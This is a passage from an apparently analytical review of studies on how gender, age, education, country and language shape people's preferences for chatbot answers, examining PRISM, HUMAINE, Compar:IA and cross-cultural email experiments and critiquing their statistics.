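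If coders make mistakes at the same rate for men and women, the mistakes make a real difference look smaller. Let $s$ be the share of real requests that the coder finds and $f$ the share of other answers that the coder wrongly marks as requests. Then

$$\text{observed gap} = (s - f) \times \text{true gap}.$$

For example, a coder who found 70% of real requests and wrongly marked 5% of the other answers would shrink every gap to 65% of its true size. The observed gap of 5.6 points would then mean a true gap of 8.6 points. Mistakes can also create a gap if they depend on how people write. If women more often wrote "polite" and men more often wrote "no attitude", a coder might recognize more of the women's requests.

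### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Wang and colleagues studied advice on personal problems, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you are short yourself. They analyzed judgments from an earlier project, in which people made more than 1,300 comparisons between answers written by nine language models to 100 dilemmas. Participants also completed a questionnaire on cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

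The groups were uneven in size. The sample included 113 women and 93 men, and 181 people from the United Kingdom but only 26 from the United States. The largest age group, 25 to 34, had 73 people, and the smallest, 45 to 54, had 30. Twenty people had a high school education or less, 121 were in the undergraduate category and 68 were in the graduate category. Wang and colleagues also grouped people by how often they used AI and split them at the median into high- and low-empathy groups.

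Nine models were ranked separately for each group of participants. Llama 3 70B came fifth overall but in the top two among people with high empathy. Qwen1.5-110B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first or second among people with low empathy. Its position differed by up to seven places between British and American participants. Women tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower than men did.

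Wang and colleagues report no significance tests, confidence intervals or effect sizes for these differences in preference, so no statistical test supports their abstract's claim of "significant demographic divides" in preferences. They tested group differences only on the empathy questionnaire, where women scored 0.13 points higher than men for cognitive empathy and 0.21 points higher for affective empathy, on a five-point scale.

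Chance could move a model several places in the ranking. Participants averaged about six comparisons each, so the 26 Americans would have made about 160. The ranking method compares eight models with a ninth, which leaves around 20 comparisons per model if evenly spread. With 20 comparisons, a model that would win half the time in the long run could easily win 40% or 60%. If several models are about equally good, a difference that large can reorder most of the ranking.

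### Which features of the advice mattered

To explain the groups' rankings, Wang and colleagues counted the models' words for emotions and for thinking, and classified the verbs that followed "I" by how much agency and power they gave the speaker. This produced 21 features for nine models. They looked for features that matched the rankings but did not test the matches statistically. With more features than models, some features will match almost any ranking by chance.

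Llama 3 70B used the fewest emotion words of any model, yet people with high empathy ranked it near the top, and participants called its answers emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B. In the example Wang and colleagues print, Llama wrote "I want to acknowledge that your feelings are valid" and spent nearly half its answer on sympathy before giving advice. A count of emotion words can miss a sentence like that, which acknowledges an emotion without naming one. Qwen's example moved quickly to suggesting what to say in a meeting.

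The proposed link between sympathy and empathetic raters is plausible, but the paper has errors that make parts of it hard to assess. Its text attributes British participants' ranking of Qwen to their greater empathy, but its table shows higher empathy scores for Americans. The text also reports a larger share of high-agency verbs for Claude 3 Opus than for Llama 3 70B (46.3% against 29.2%), but the chart reverses these figures. This discrepancy undermines the claim that Claude 3 Opus was the overall favorite partly because of its assertive tone.

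### How far the results conflict

| | Cheng and colleagues | Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Rated answers in their own PRISM conversations | Wrote general instructions for an AI | Compared advice on someone else's dilemma |
| What the researchers measured | Human-like wording | Requests for politeness, friendliness and human simulation | Rankings of nine models |
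| Men and women | No significant difference, no estimate | Men asked for politeness less often, by about 6 points | Different rankings, no test |
| Education | Not reported | Graduates asked for politeness less often, by 9 to 11 points | Different rankings, no test |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different qualities. An answer can be polite but impersonal, like "Please find the requested figures below", or sound human without being polite, like "no idea, mate". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also ran regressions on human simulation, the quality in their study closest to what HumT measures. Among participants who mentioned it, men were 8 points less likely than women to want it, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 25 points less likely to 9 points more). Excluding participants with mixed feelings reduced the gap to 5 points, which was also not significant.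 No age group differed significantly from the youngest in either analysis.

Neither people's stated wishes nor their choices show a detectable difference by gender or age in how much they want answers to sound human. Both findings are imprecise. Only 229 people mentioned human simulation, and the interval for graduates is wide enough to extend beyond the largest possible difference.

The overall preferences also conflict less than they appear to. Of the participants who raised the subject, 57% wanted human simulation, but they made up only about 9% of all participants. Another 5% of all participants rejected it. The rest said nothing clear about it, and their choices could easily produce an average preference for less human-like answers.

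When people don't mention a quality in a short answer, though, it is hard to tell whether they value it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people may leave out a quality they want because they take it for granted. This could also affect group differences. If women had encountered more rude chatbots or rude people online, they might mention politeness more often than men even if both groups valued it equally.

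A general instruction also covers situations that may never come up in a choice between two answers. Someone who writes "always be polite" is partly guarding against a chatbot that insults people. If both answers are polite, this person has to choose on other grounds, and the choice doesn't show their preference for politeness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale were surprised that so many people asked for politeness when chatbots are already quite polite.

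Preferences can also depend on the situation. One participant wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Choices in PRISM also varied by topic. For greetings, the preferred answers were 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, though not significantly so. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the preference for impersonal answers was strongest in PRISM because many of its conversations concern values, where people may not want a chatbot to assert its own opinions.

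Differences in topic could also explain why sympathy seems to matter more in the study of dilemmas, but the evidence is mixed. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, Cheng and colleagues found that people asking for life advice also preferred less human-like answers. Those people had asked the questions themselves, though, while Wang and colleagues' participants judged advice to another person. A rater might want practical steps for their own problem and still think that a distressed stranger needs comfort first. The gap between high-empathy and low-empathy raters could reflect different beliefs about what the stranger needs.

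PRISM recorded both the wishes and the choices of the same people, so researchers could use it to check whether the 131 participants who asked for human simulation chose answers with higher HumT scores than the 76 who rejected it. Chen and colleagues found a similar link for length between requests and later scores.

Even if raters' wishes affect their choices, a gender difference in wishes might not be detectable in those choices. Suppose people who ask for politeness choose the more personable of two answers 60% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. Women ask for politeness 5.6 points more often than men, so they would choose the personable answer only 0.8 points more often (5.6% of the 15-point difference). Detecting that gap would take about 55,000 independent comparisons per group, and PRISM has 8,011 conversations in total. On the same assumptions, the 12.5-point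 difference in requests for friendliness would produce a 1.9-point gap, which would take about 11,000 comparisons per group to detect. Cheng and colleagues would therefore probably have found no significant gender difference in PRISM even if men's and women's wishes differ as much as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale estimate.

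## Age and the ranking of models

Cheng and colleagues found no significant age difference in how PRISM participants responded to human-like language, but HUMAINE, a larger project, found that younger and older people prefer different chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that age divided people more than ethnicity or politics, the other two characteristics they studied. Different tastes in style could explain the age divide, but a chatbot's rank also depends on its other qualities, and HUMAINE's published results don't isolate style.

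### One conversation with two chatbots

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, the company where all three authors work. Their conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences suits Prolific's business of recruiting participants, but they have released the participants' votes for others to check.

They recruited for 22 groups, or strata. Each country had three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups, and there were three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several strata, for example as a Hispanic Democrat aged 25. Each session went like this:

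1. The participant chooses a topic. According to the project's launch post, *HUMAINE* (2025), the instructions asked for something "relevant to your work, studies, hobbies, or daily life".
2. The participant types a message, and two unnamed chatbots, out of a set of 28, answer it side by side.
3. The conversation continues for at least three turns, and every message goes to both chatbots. The median conversation had six turns.
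4. The participant picks one chatbot or declares a tie on five questions.

The five questions cover core task performance and reasoning; communication style and presentation; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; trust, ethics and safety; and the overall winner. Communication style includes language, tone, personality and whether the amount of detail is appropriate.

HUMAINE's participants brought topics from their own lives, so their ratings are close to ratings of answers they needed themselves. The 119,890 judgments amount to about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per participant. HUMAINE therefore avoids the weakness of DICES, where a few people supplied hundreds of ratings each.

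Within each stratum, the software more often paired chatbots whose results so far were similar, because a close contest gives more information about the ranking than a lopsided one. Younger and older people therefore may not have judged the same mix of pairs.

### From votes to a ranking

Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups. For each of the five questions, every chatbot $i$ has a baseline skill $\theta_i$. It also has an adjustment $u_i$ for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group, and these add up:

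$$\Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}.$$

The advantage of chatbot $A$ over chatbot $B$ for a particular rater is then

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_A - \Delta u_B).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The advantage determines the probability of each outcome:

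$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu.$$

Each question has its own tie parameter $\nu$, which is the same for raters of all ages. It is higher for questions on which people often can't choose.

In an invented example, $A$'s baseline is 0.03 above $B$'s, and $\nu$ is 0.22, which means that evenly matched chatbots tie 10% of the time. Without any group adjustments, $A$ wins 46.4% of comparisons and $B$ wins 43.7%. If the adjustment for people aged 55 and over is −0.05 for $A$ and +0.05 for $B$, then $A$ wins 43.8% of comparisons in that group and $B$ wins 46.3%. $B$ now ranks above $A$, although $A$'s share of wins fell by less than three percentage points.

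Petrova and colleagues use partial pooling, which estimates all the adjustments for a characteristic together. Estimating each adjustment from one group's votes alone would exaggerate the differences, because every group's results include some chance variation. A shared parameter $\tau$ sets the typical size of the adjustments. If age groups differ consistently across many chatbots, the estimate of $\tau$ for age is large and the age adjustments remain large. If the differences look like noise, $\tau$ is small and the adjustments shrink toward zero.

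The last step is post-stratification, which reweights the groups to match their shares of the population. Suppose a chatbot's adjustment is +0.06 for the youngest age band, 0 for the middle one and −0.06 for the oldest. These average to zero in a sample with equal numbers in each band, but to −0.009 in a population that is 25% young, 35% middle-aged and 40% older. That lowers the chatbot's skill by about 0.005 after the division by $\sqrt{3}$. Petrova and colleagues take the real shares from US and UK census data. They then calculate how many points each chatbot would get if it faced each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

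Reweighting corrects the size of each group in the sample, but it can't make the people in a group typical of that group. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared a Prolific sample with a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI, and some of its attitudes toward AI differed even after the researchers controlled for demographics. HUMAINE's weights cover politics but not education or experience with AI. Compared with others their age, people over 55 who take part in online studies may use technology more like younger people. If so, HUMAINE would understate the age difference in the population.

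The formula also assumes that age has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. In the US, the interaction between age and politics, meaning their combined effect beyond their separate ones, accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups. For age and ethnicity, the figure was 41%, although no group's tie rate was more than 2.0 percentage points from what adding the separate effects would predict. This is only an indirect check, since raters in two groups can declare ties equally often and still choose opposite winners.

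### How the rankings changed with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 came second, followed by a close group that included Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average number of places, in either direction, between a chatbot's rank in a group and its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. The next table shows the largest change they describe for a single chatbot, together with the change in ties.

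| | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium's rank in the US | 1st | 5th |
| Magistral Medium's rank in the UK | 2nd | 10th |
| Ties on the overall winner | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| Ties on core task performance | 32% | 39% |

The older the raters, the better Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and it came first among older people in both countries. The launch post, *HUMAINE*, covers an earlier version of the data with 27 chatbots. It says that differences between groups were not large enough to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The paper emphasizes the differences more, but the two accounts are compatible because a chatbot can lead overall while those below it change places from group to group.

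Chance alone probably doesn't explain the age result, because it should move the chatbots' ranks about as far for ethnicity and politics as for age. The comparison is imperfect because partial pooling removes less noise from a characteristic with a large $\tau$, so the age rankings may contain more noise than the others. The paper also gives no margin of error for Magistral Medium's rank in each age band. The researchers chose this model to illustrate the divide, so its shift is probably larger than most.

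The rise in ties is also larger than chance would easily produce. Each stratum had at least 1,848 comparisons, so each age band had at least about 3,700 across the two countries. With that many comparisons, the increase of 2.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell chatbots apart on their core usefulness. Older people might instead be more willing to say they can't decide. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans aged 65 and over were the most likely to say they were unsure how AI would affect society or themselves. But if a general habit of this kind explained the ties, older people should also declare more ties on communication style, where the paper reports similar rates of 17% to 20% across age groups. That three-point range is about as large as the overall increase in ties, so the rates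 for style may be less flat than they seem. The pairing method could also contribute if older people happened to see more evenly matched pairs.

Younger and older people could prefer opposite styles even though they rate answers as tied on style about equally often.

### From a chatbot's rank to its style

Magistral Medium may rank lower among older people because they care more about trust, or because younger people care more about a smooth conversation. The model ranked 2nd for how smoothly it interacted, 7th for core task performance and 12th for trust, ethics and safety. Younger people may also like how it formats its answers. The results don't directly support any of these explanations.

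People of different ages may also have asked about different things, as Kirk and colleagues found in PRISM. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, classified HUMAINE's conversations by topic, health was the most common at 12.9%, followed by sports at 8.8% and technology at 8.1%. The paper doesn't break these figures down by age. If older people asked more about health, a chatbot that handled medical questions well would rise in their ranking even if everyone had the same taste in style. The launch post lists research on how topics interact with demographics as a next step.

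A shift of several places may also reflect only a small change in people's choices. Suppose the 28 chatbots were evenly spaced and the best beat the worst 82% of the time. With the same tie parameter as in the earlier example, a chatbot that moved up 2.8 places would go from winning 45% of its comparisons with a rival that had been its equal to winning about 50%. Where chatbots are closer in strength, an even smaller change would move one just as far. Prolific's later update, *The State of HUMAINE*, also reports that a slight change in each person's choices can move a chatbot several places, especially in the middle of the ranking.

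Magistral Medium's first place among young Americans is harder to dismiss as a swap between neighbors in the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear lead overall.

Petrova and colleagues didn't recruit equal numbers by gender or education, and their formula doesn't adjust for either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were less likely to ask for a friendly, supportive chatbot. If HUMAINE's oldest age band contained more men than its youngest, a gender difference like this could appear as an age difference.

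The most direct test would be to measure the style of the answers and estimate its effect on choices in each age group. The HUMAINE paper doesn't do this. GPT-4.1 also rated the conversations for qualities such as task complexity and user engagement, but the paper doesn't report the length or formatting of the answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) relates style to votes on a French website, Compar:IA, but not separately by age group. Its ranking formula includes formatting, length and language features, as well as which model wrote each answer. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with people's choices. Applying the method to HUMAINE would require adding interaction terms that let the effect of each style feature vary by age group.

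### Ratings of communication style

HUMAINE asked people to judge communication style directly, which might seem to avoid the problem. The models' rankings differed across its five questions. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came 2nd on core task performance but 8th on communication style. It is less clear which model came first on style, because the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro in its results section and DeepSeek V3 in its discussion.

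Neither the paper nor the later update ranks models on communication style for each age group, though researchers could calculate such a ranking from the released data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses the votes to study ways of combining preferences. It confirms that each vote is recorded with the rater's age, but it divides raters by ethnicity and politics. Prolific's *Leaderboards* page offers comparisons by question and across the 22 groups.

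Even that ranking may measure style less than its name suggests. In Prolific's analysis of the five answers, a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Someone who prefers one chatbot overall tends to prefer it on everything else, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect. Ratings of different qualities also overlapped in a pilot study for HUMAINE. Its 514 participants rated chatbots on 30 qualities, which the researchers tried to sort into five categories. The estimated correlations between some categories exceeded 1, which is impossible for real correlations and usually means that the categories aren't distinct. An older person who rates a chatbot highly for communication style may therefore mainly mean that it was useful.

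The strength of the link between each question and the common factor varied by less than 0.04 across demographic groups, including between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 55 and over. Communication style therefore seems to be tied to the general verdict about equally in both age groups, though the groups may still have different ideas of good style.

### Length in the later data

Prolific's update, which includes a measure of length, covers 51 chatbots and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, collected through June 2026. When one chatbot was more verbose than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning were 6% lower, or 4% lower after adjusting for each chatbot's general strength. With that gap in verbosity, the wordier of two otherwise equal chatbots would win about 49% of the votes.

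This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that length had the strongest association with scores in PRISM. But PRISM's answers were very short, so extra length may have added information that people wanted. The measures may differ too. Chen and colleagues counted words, whereas Prolific says its surface measures are proxies scored by a language model, which may have marked an answer as verbose only when it seemed padded. Prolific also reports that the winning answer was the wordier one in only about 15% of cases. Since the odds were close to even, the losing answer was probably wordier about as often, which suggests that most pairs received the same verbosity score. A measure that coarse could miss a moderate preference for length.

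Prolific doesn't report the effect of verbosity by age, and the average could mask a difference between age groups. If verbosity multiplied a chatbot's odds of winning a vote by 1.10 among younger people and by 0.84 among older people, two equally large groups would still average about 0.96. The wordier chatbot would win 52% of the younger group's votes and 46% of the older group's.

The update gives no corresponding estimate for lists, headings or bold text. It links rankings to style when comparing countries, but not when comparing age groups. Some chatbots that Prolific considers strong on substance ranked three to four places higher in the US, and some that it considers strong on style ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

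Outside researchers can't fill this gap from the votes alone, because Prolific doesn't release the conversations and so they can't see the length or formatting of the answers. Prolific could estimate the effect of length at different ages by adding an interaction between verbosity and age to the regression it has already run.

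## Country, language and culture

Prolific found some differences between American and British voters, but people in both countries speak English and share many writing habits. Tastes might differ more between people who speak different languages or learned different customs for making requests and giving bad news. Some theories of communication give reasons to expect this, although they describe how people talk and write to one another, not what they want from a chatbot.

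### High-context and low-context communication

The best-known theory comes from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall's *Beyond Culture* (1976). In low-context communication, speakers put most of their meaning into words, while in high-context communication they expect listeners to work much of it out from the situation and the relationship. Researchers usually treat the United States as a low-context culture and Japan as a high-context one. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who can't finish in time might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might answer "It is possible" and expect the listener to notice the hesitation.

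*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation for cultural differences in directness. People in close-knit societies share more background knowledge, so a hint is often enough. They also care more about protecting relationships, so they soften requests and disagreements with apologies and polite forms.

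In 1966 the linguist Robert Kaplan argued, based on English essays by foreign students, that each language has its own customary way of developing a paragraph. In his account, English writers state a point and then support it directly, while writers of some Asian languages approach the point indirectly.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a business plan is ready to show to investors. One answer begins "No, the revenue forecast is too optimistic" and gives reasons under headings. Another praises the idea, mentions that investors often ask about forecasts, and suggests that a second look might help. If the two theories carry over to chatbots, American raters should choose the first answer more often than Japanese raters do. The group-by-style interaction for directness would then be positive for Americans and negative for Japanese raters, and the same might be true for explicit structure.

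Neither theory clearly predicts a difference in length. A low-context answer may be longer because it spells everything out, or shorter because it leaves out apologies and polite openings.

Even the prediction about directness is uncertain. Hints work between people who know each other, and a chatbot may have almost no information about its user, so a Japanese user might want plainer statements from a chatbot than from a colleague. Polite indirectness also protects working relationships, which people may not feel they have with a chatbot.

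Critics often object that these theories treat everyone in a country as if they communicated alike. "High-context" describes an average at most, because people in one country differ by region, class and profession, and the same person can be blunt with a sibling and indirect with a manager. Kaplan's evidence has another weakness, since students may organize an essay oddly because they are still learning the language they are writing in. There is also less direct evidence for Hall's theory than its fame suggests. Sakai and colleagues note that, after decades of research, few studies have tested his contrast directly in email.

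### Emails in Japan and the United States

Sakai and colleagues ran such a test with 86 full-time workers in Japan and 89 in the United States. Each participant wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: a request for a favor, a disagreement and a refusal. They wrote the first without help. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, which they could edit. One draft was fairly direct and the other was full of apologies. The researchers translated the Japanese emails into English and counted how many markers of high-context style, such as apologies, polite request forms and words like "sincerely", appeared per 100 words.

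Without AI, Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers, as Hall's theory predicts. This is evidence of how people write to a boss, which may differ from what they like to read. The next table shows the results when participants used the drafts.

| | Change in markers, direct draft | Change in markers, apologetic draft | Share of final email taken from direct draft | Share taken from apologetic draft |
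|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 | 86.9% | 90.4% |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Both groups' emails changed most when the draft clashed with their usual style. This follows almost automatically from how much of the drafts they kept. If a share $r$ of the final email comes from the draft, and the draft and the person's own writing have scores $D$ and $O$, then

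$$\text{change in score} \approx r\,(D - O).$$

With $r$ near 0.9, a draft that is far from the person's own style produces a large change whatever the person's taste. In the researchers' regression, each extra marker in a participant's unaided email went with a change 0.93 markers lower, so very little of the participant's own style survived. (Chance variation in the first email would also push this figure toward −1.)

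The amount of text that participants kept is better evidence of taste. Japanese participants kept significantly more of the apologetic draft than of the direct one, by 3.5 percentage points, while Americans kept about the same share of each. This fits a mild Japanese preference for the apologetic style. But participants never chose between the two drafts, and they were deciding what to send under their own names, so they may have been guessing what a boss would accept. If so, their edits are closer to ratings made on behalf of an imagined user than to ratings based on the rater's own needs.

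Tenzer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five American workplace emails into Japanese under three prompts. The first only asked for a translation. The second also asked for a polite tone suited to a Japanese supervisor, and the third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate each translation's politeness, directness and formality were on seven-point scales. The average ratings for the three prompts, in order, were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83. Both of the more detailed prompts scored significantly higher than the plain one, but they didn't differ significantly from each other.

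The readers therefore slightly preferred translations that followed Japanese customs, but this doesn't show that they preferred indirectness. The detailed prompts changed the forms of address and increased the number of intensifying words from 7 to 12, mostly in apologies and thanks, but barely changed how directly the emails stated their purpose. The researchers also classified the directness of only four to six statements in each set of five emails, which is too few to reveal a trend.

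Tenzer and colleagues recruited no American readers, so their results can't show a difference between countries. They also asked readers to respond as the supervisor receiving the email, and people may expect more deference from an employee than from a chatbot.

### Values in five countries

The Community Alignment dataset covers chatbot answers in several languages, but its designers were interested in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the dataset and an earlier survey, both of which cover the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

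For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the five national populations. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. Participants in India read in Hindi or English, and the others read in English, French, Italian or Portuguese, depending on their country.

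In each set of four answers, the researchers prepared two that took opposite sides on a question of values and one that was balanced. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Most sets contrasted traditional or religious values with secular ones, or physical and economic security with self-expression. Others contrasted the individual with the group, or traditional gender roles with progressive ones.

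The dataset has 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. To get varied answers for it, the researchers instructed a model to write responses that "represent diverse values". They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes the model less likely to add another of the same kind. Ordinary sampling gave much less variety. About 15% of its sets of four answers included one with traditional values, compared with 60% under the new method.

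None of the four contrasts concerns length, formatting or directness, but the answers may still differ in style by accident. In the researchers' example, one reply to a grieving user appeals to faith and another gives secular advice, and either could also be longer or warmer. Researchers could measure these features in the released answers and estimate their effect in each country. They could also search the raters' written reasons, which accompany 44% of the comparisons, for mentions of length or format.

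Such an analysis would work only if the answers differed enough in style. If all four candidate answers use headings, participants can't show that they dislike them. Country and language also mostly coincide in the survey, so a difference between French and Italian participants could come from either.

The survey results support the criticism of national labels. In all five countries, a substantial share of people leaned toward each of the four combinations of the two main value contrasts. Style preferences might be more uniform than values, but a researcher would need evidence to assume that.

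### Regional differences in PRISM

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for regional differences in what PRISM participants said they wanted from an AI. Nordic participants were about 19 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar participants to ask for customization (95% interval 9 to 29 points). Participants from Germanic Europe were about 21 points more likely to ask for prudence (95% interval 11 to 32 points). These differences are large given that only 12% of all participants asked for customization and 18% for prudence.

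Customization meant adapting to the situation or to the individual user. Prudence meant things like admitting uncertainty, asking clarifying questions and considering several viewpoints. Neither is a preference about formatting, and wanting a prudent answer is not the same as wanting a long one, though a prudent answer might well be longer.

The question's wording may have contributed to the Nordic result. It invited participants to specify adaptations if they wanted the AI to behave differently in different contexts, and answers that did so would often have been coded as customization. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that a German skepticism about machines might explain the requests for prudence, but say they are unsure how to interpret the other regional results.

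The regional labels are also broader than the sample. Participants from Sub-Saharan Africa were 8 points less likely to ask for a variety of viewpoints, but the African participants all came from a single country. The result describes some English-speaking online workers there and may not apply to the rest of the region.

### Votes by language

The French government's Compar:IA website has collected many more preferences over ordinary chatbot answers. *compar:IA* (2026), its developers' account of the project, reports over 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. *What Wins a Vote?* analyzes 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. The table gives its estimates for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature between two answers, adjusted for the other features and for which models wrote the answers. The last column converts each estimate into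 a share of votes between otherwise evenly matched answers.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| More list items | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Like the English-speaking raters in most of the earlier studies, people voting in French on Compar:IA tended to choose answers with more text and more formatting. Extra length had less effect when the answers were already long. One standard deviation of it raised the odds of an answer being chosen by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. The median Compar:IA answer had 691 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), while PRISM's median was 57 words. If PRISM's raters preferred length more strongly than Compar:IA's, this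 difference in answer length could therefore explain it without any difference in culture.

The French estimates are hard to compare with English ones because Compar:IA's researchers counted tokens, while Prolific used a language model's judgment of verbosity. British and American voters in Prolific's data were slightly less likely to choose the wordier chatbot, but given the different measures, this may not mean that French speakers are more tolerant of length.

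Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, estimates the effects of length, headings, bold text and lists in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. These estimates aren't comparable with the French ones either, because Arena uses relative differences between answers and the French analysis uses raw ones. For example, the relative difference between 4 bold phrases and 2 is the same as between 40 and 20, but the raw differences are 2 and 20.

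Chatbot rankings offer an indirect test of whether French speakers have distinctive tastes, and they show no sign of it. If French speakers did, Compar:IA's ranking should match Arena's ranking for French prompts better than Arena's ranking for all prompts. *What Wins a Vote?* reports correlations of 0.78 with the French ranking and 0.79 with the overall one. The test is rough because the first correlation covers 40 models and the second covers 49.

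*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents human comparisons in several languages, reports a contrary result. The researchers trained one reward model on English comparisons and another on multilingual ones, then used each to train a chatbot. With the English reward model, the chatbot used substantially more headings, bold text and lists. With the multilingual one, its average answer length on three benchmarks changed little, from 0.1% longer to 4.8% shorter. The researchers suspect that the English comparisons favor longer answers. The English-language raters may have liked length more, or they may have judged different kinds of questions, where longer answers were better.

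A language label also reveals little about who voted. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data include each prompt's language but not the voter's identity, and that one person may have voted many times. Compar:IA's release has no user identifiers either. A vote on a French prompt could come from someone in Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, or from someone elsewhere who is learning French.

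Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena with better information about its voters. The company verifies them, allows one account each, and reports their continent, age, education and language. About 32% of voters are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Across all users, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI does not break these figures down by group.

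These data could help separate the effects of country and language. English accounts for 64.8% of use, but only 27% of users live in North America or Oceania, so many people elsewhere must be writing in English. Researchers could compare the effect of length among English prompts from different continents, and among prompts in different languages from the same continent.

### What else differs between countries

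Chatbots write better in some languages than in others, and this can look like a difference in raters' taste. Suppose each sentence a chatbot writes in some language has a 5% chance of containing a noticeable mistake. A five-sentence answer would be free of mistakes 77% of the time, and a ten-sentence answer 60% of the time. Speakers of that language would choose long answers less often than English speakers do, even if both groups liked length equally. The possible gibberish in the longest answers in *PARIKSHA* is an extreme case of this.

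*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a public arena in Basque where voters could judge the quality of the content and the language separately. Separate judgments would make it possible to tell when a chatbot lost because of its poor Basque, though neither isolates style.

Chatbots may also write in a different style in each language. Sakai and colleagues found that drafts from three models contained more high-context markers when the prompts were in Japanese rather than English. Japanese and American raters who used their own languages would then be choosing among different kinds of answers. The same content can also take more tokens in one language than in another, so a doubling of length is easier to compare across languages than an extra 100 tokens.

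PRISM avoids these problems by using almost only English, but this leaves out many of the people whose tastes might differ most. Many of its participants from other countries will have read enough English to absorb its conventions, so PRISM could understate cultural differences. It could also create false ones, because someone reading in a second language may prefer short answers that take less effort, but might want longer ones in their first language.

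People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Let $u$ be how much a person likes an answer, and suppose the person's score for it is

$$s = a + b\,u,$$

where $a$ is the person's general generosity and $b$ is how much of the scale they use. Comparing two answers scored by the same person removes $a$ but leaves $b\,(u_1 - u_2)$. If people in one country spread their scores twice as widely, every style feature will appear to matter twice as much to them. Recording only which answer scored higher removes both $a$ and $b$, although countries could still differ in how readily people declare a tie.

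Familiarity with AI and attitudes toward it also vary by country. In the email experiment, 96.6% of the eligible Japanese participants asked for both AI drafts, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. Sakai and colleagues analyzed only the people who asked for both, so their American sample leaves out many who would rather write for themselves. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 50% of Americans, but only 28% of Japanese people, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In an earlier study they cite, Indian participants accepted 25% of an AI's autocomplete suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. A group that is more willing to accept AI suggestions in general may appear to like the AI's style.

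Arena voters are not typical of their countries either. Among Scale AI's users, 88.6% have a college degree and the median age is 31. If its Asian users are younger or more technically trained than its North American users, a difference between the continents could reflect age or occupation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes toward AI, while national culture mattered less. Although that research covers attitudes rather than style preferences, a comparison of countries should at least adjust for those three characteristics before attributing any remaining difference to culture.

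## Differences between groups and differences between individuals

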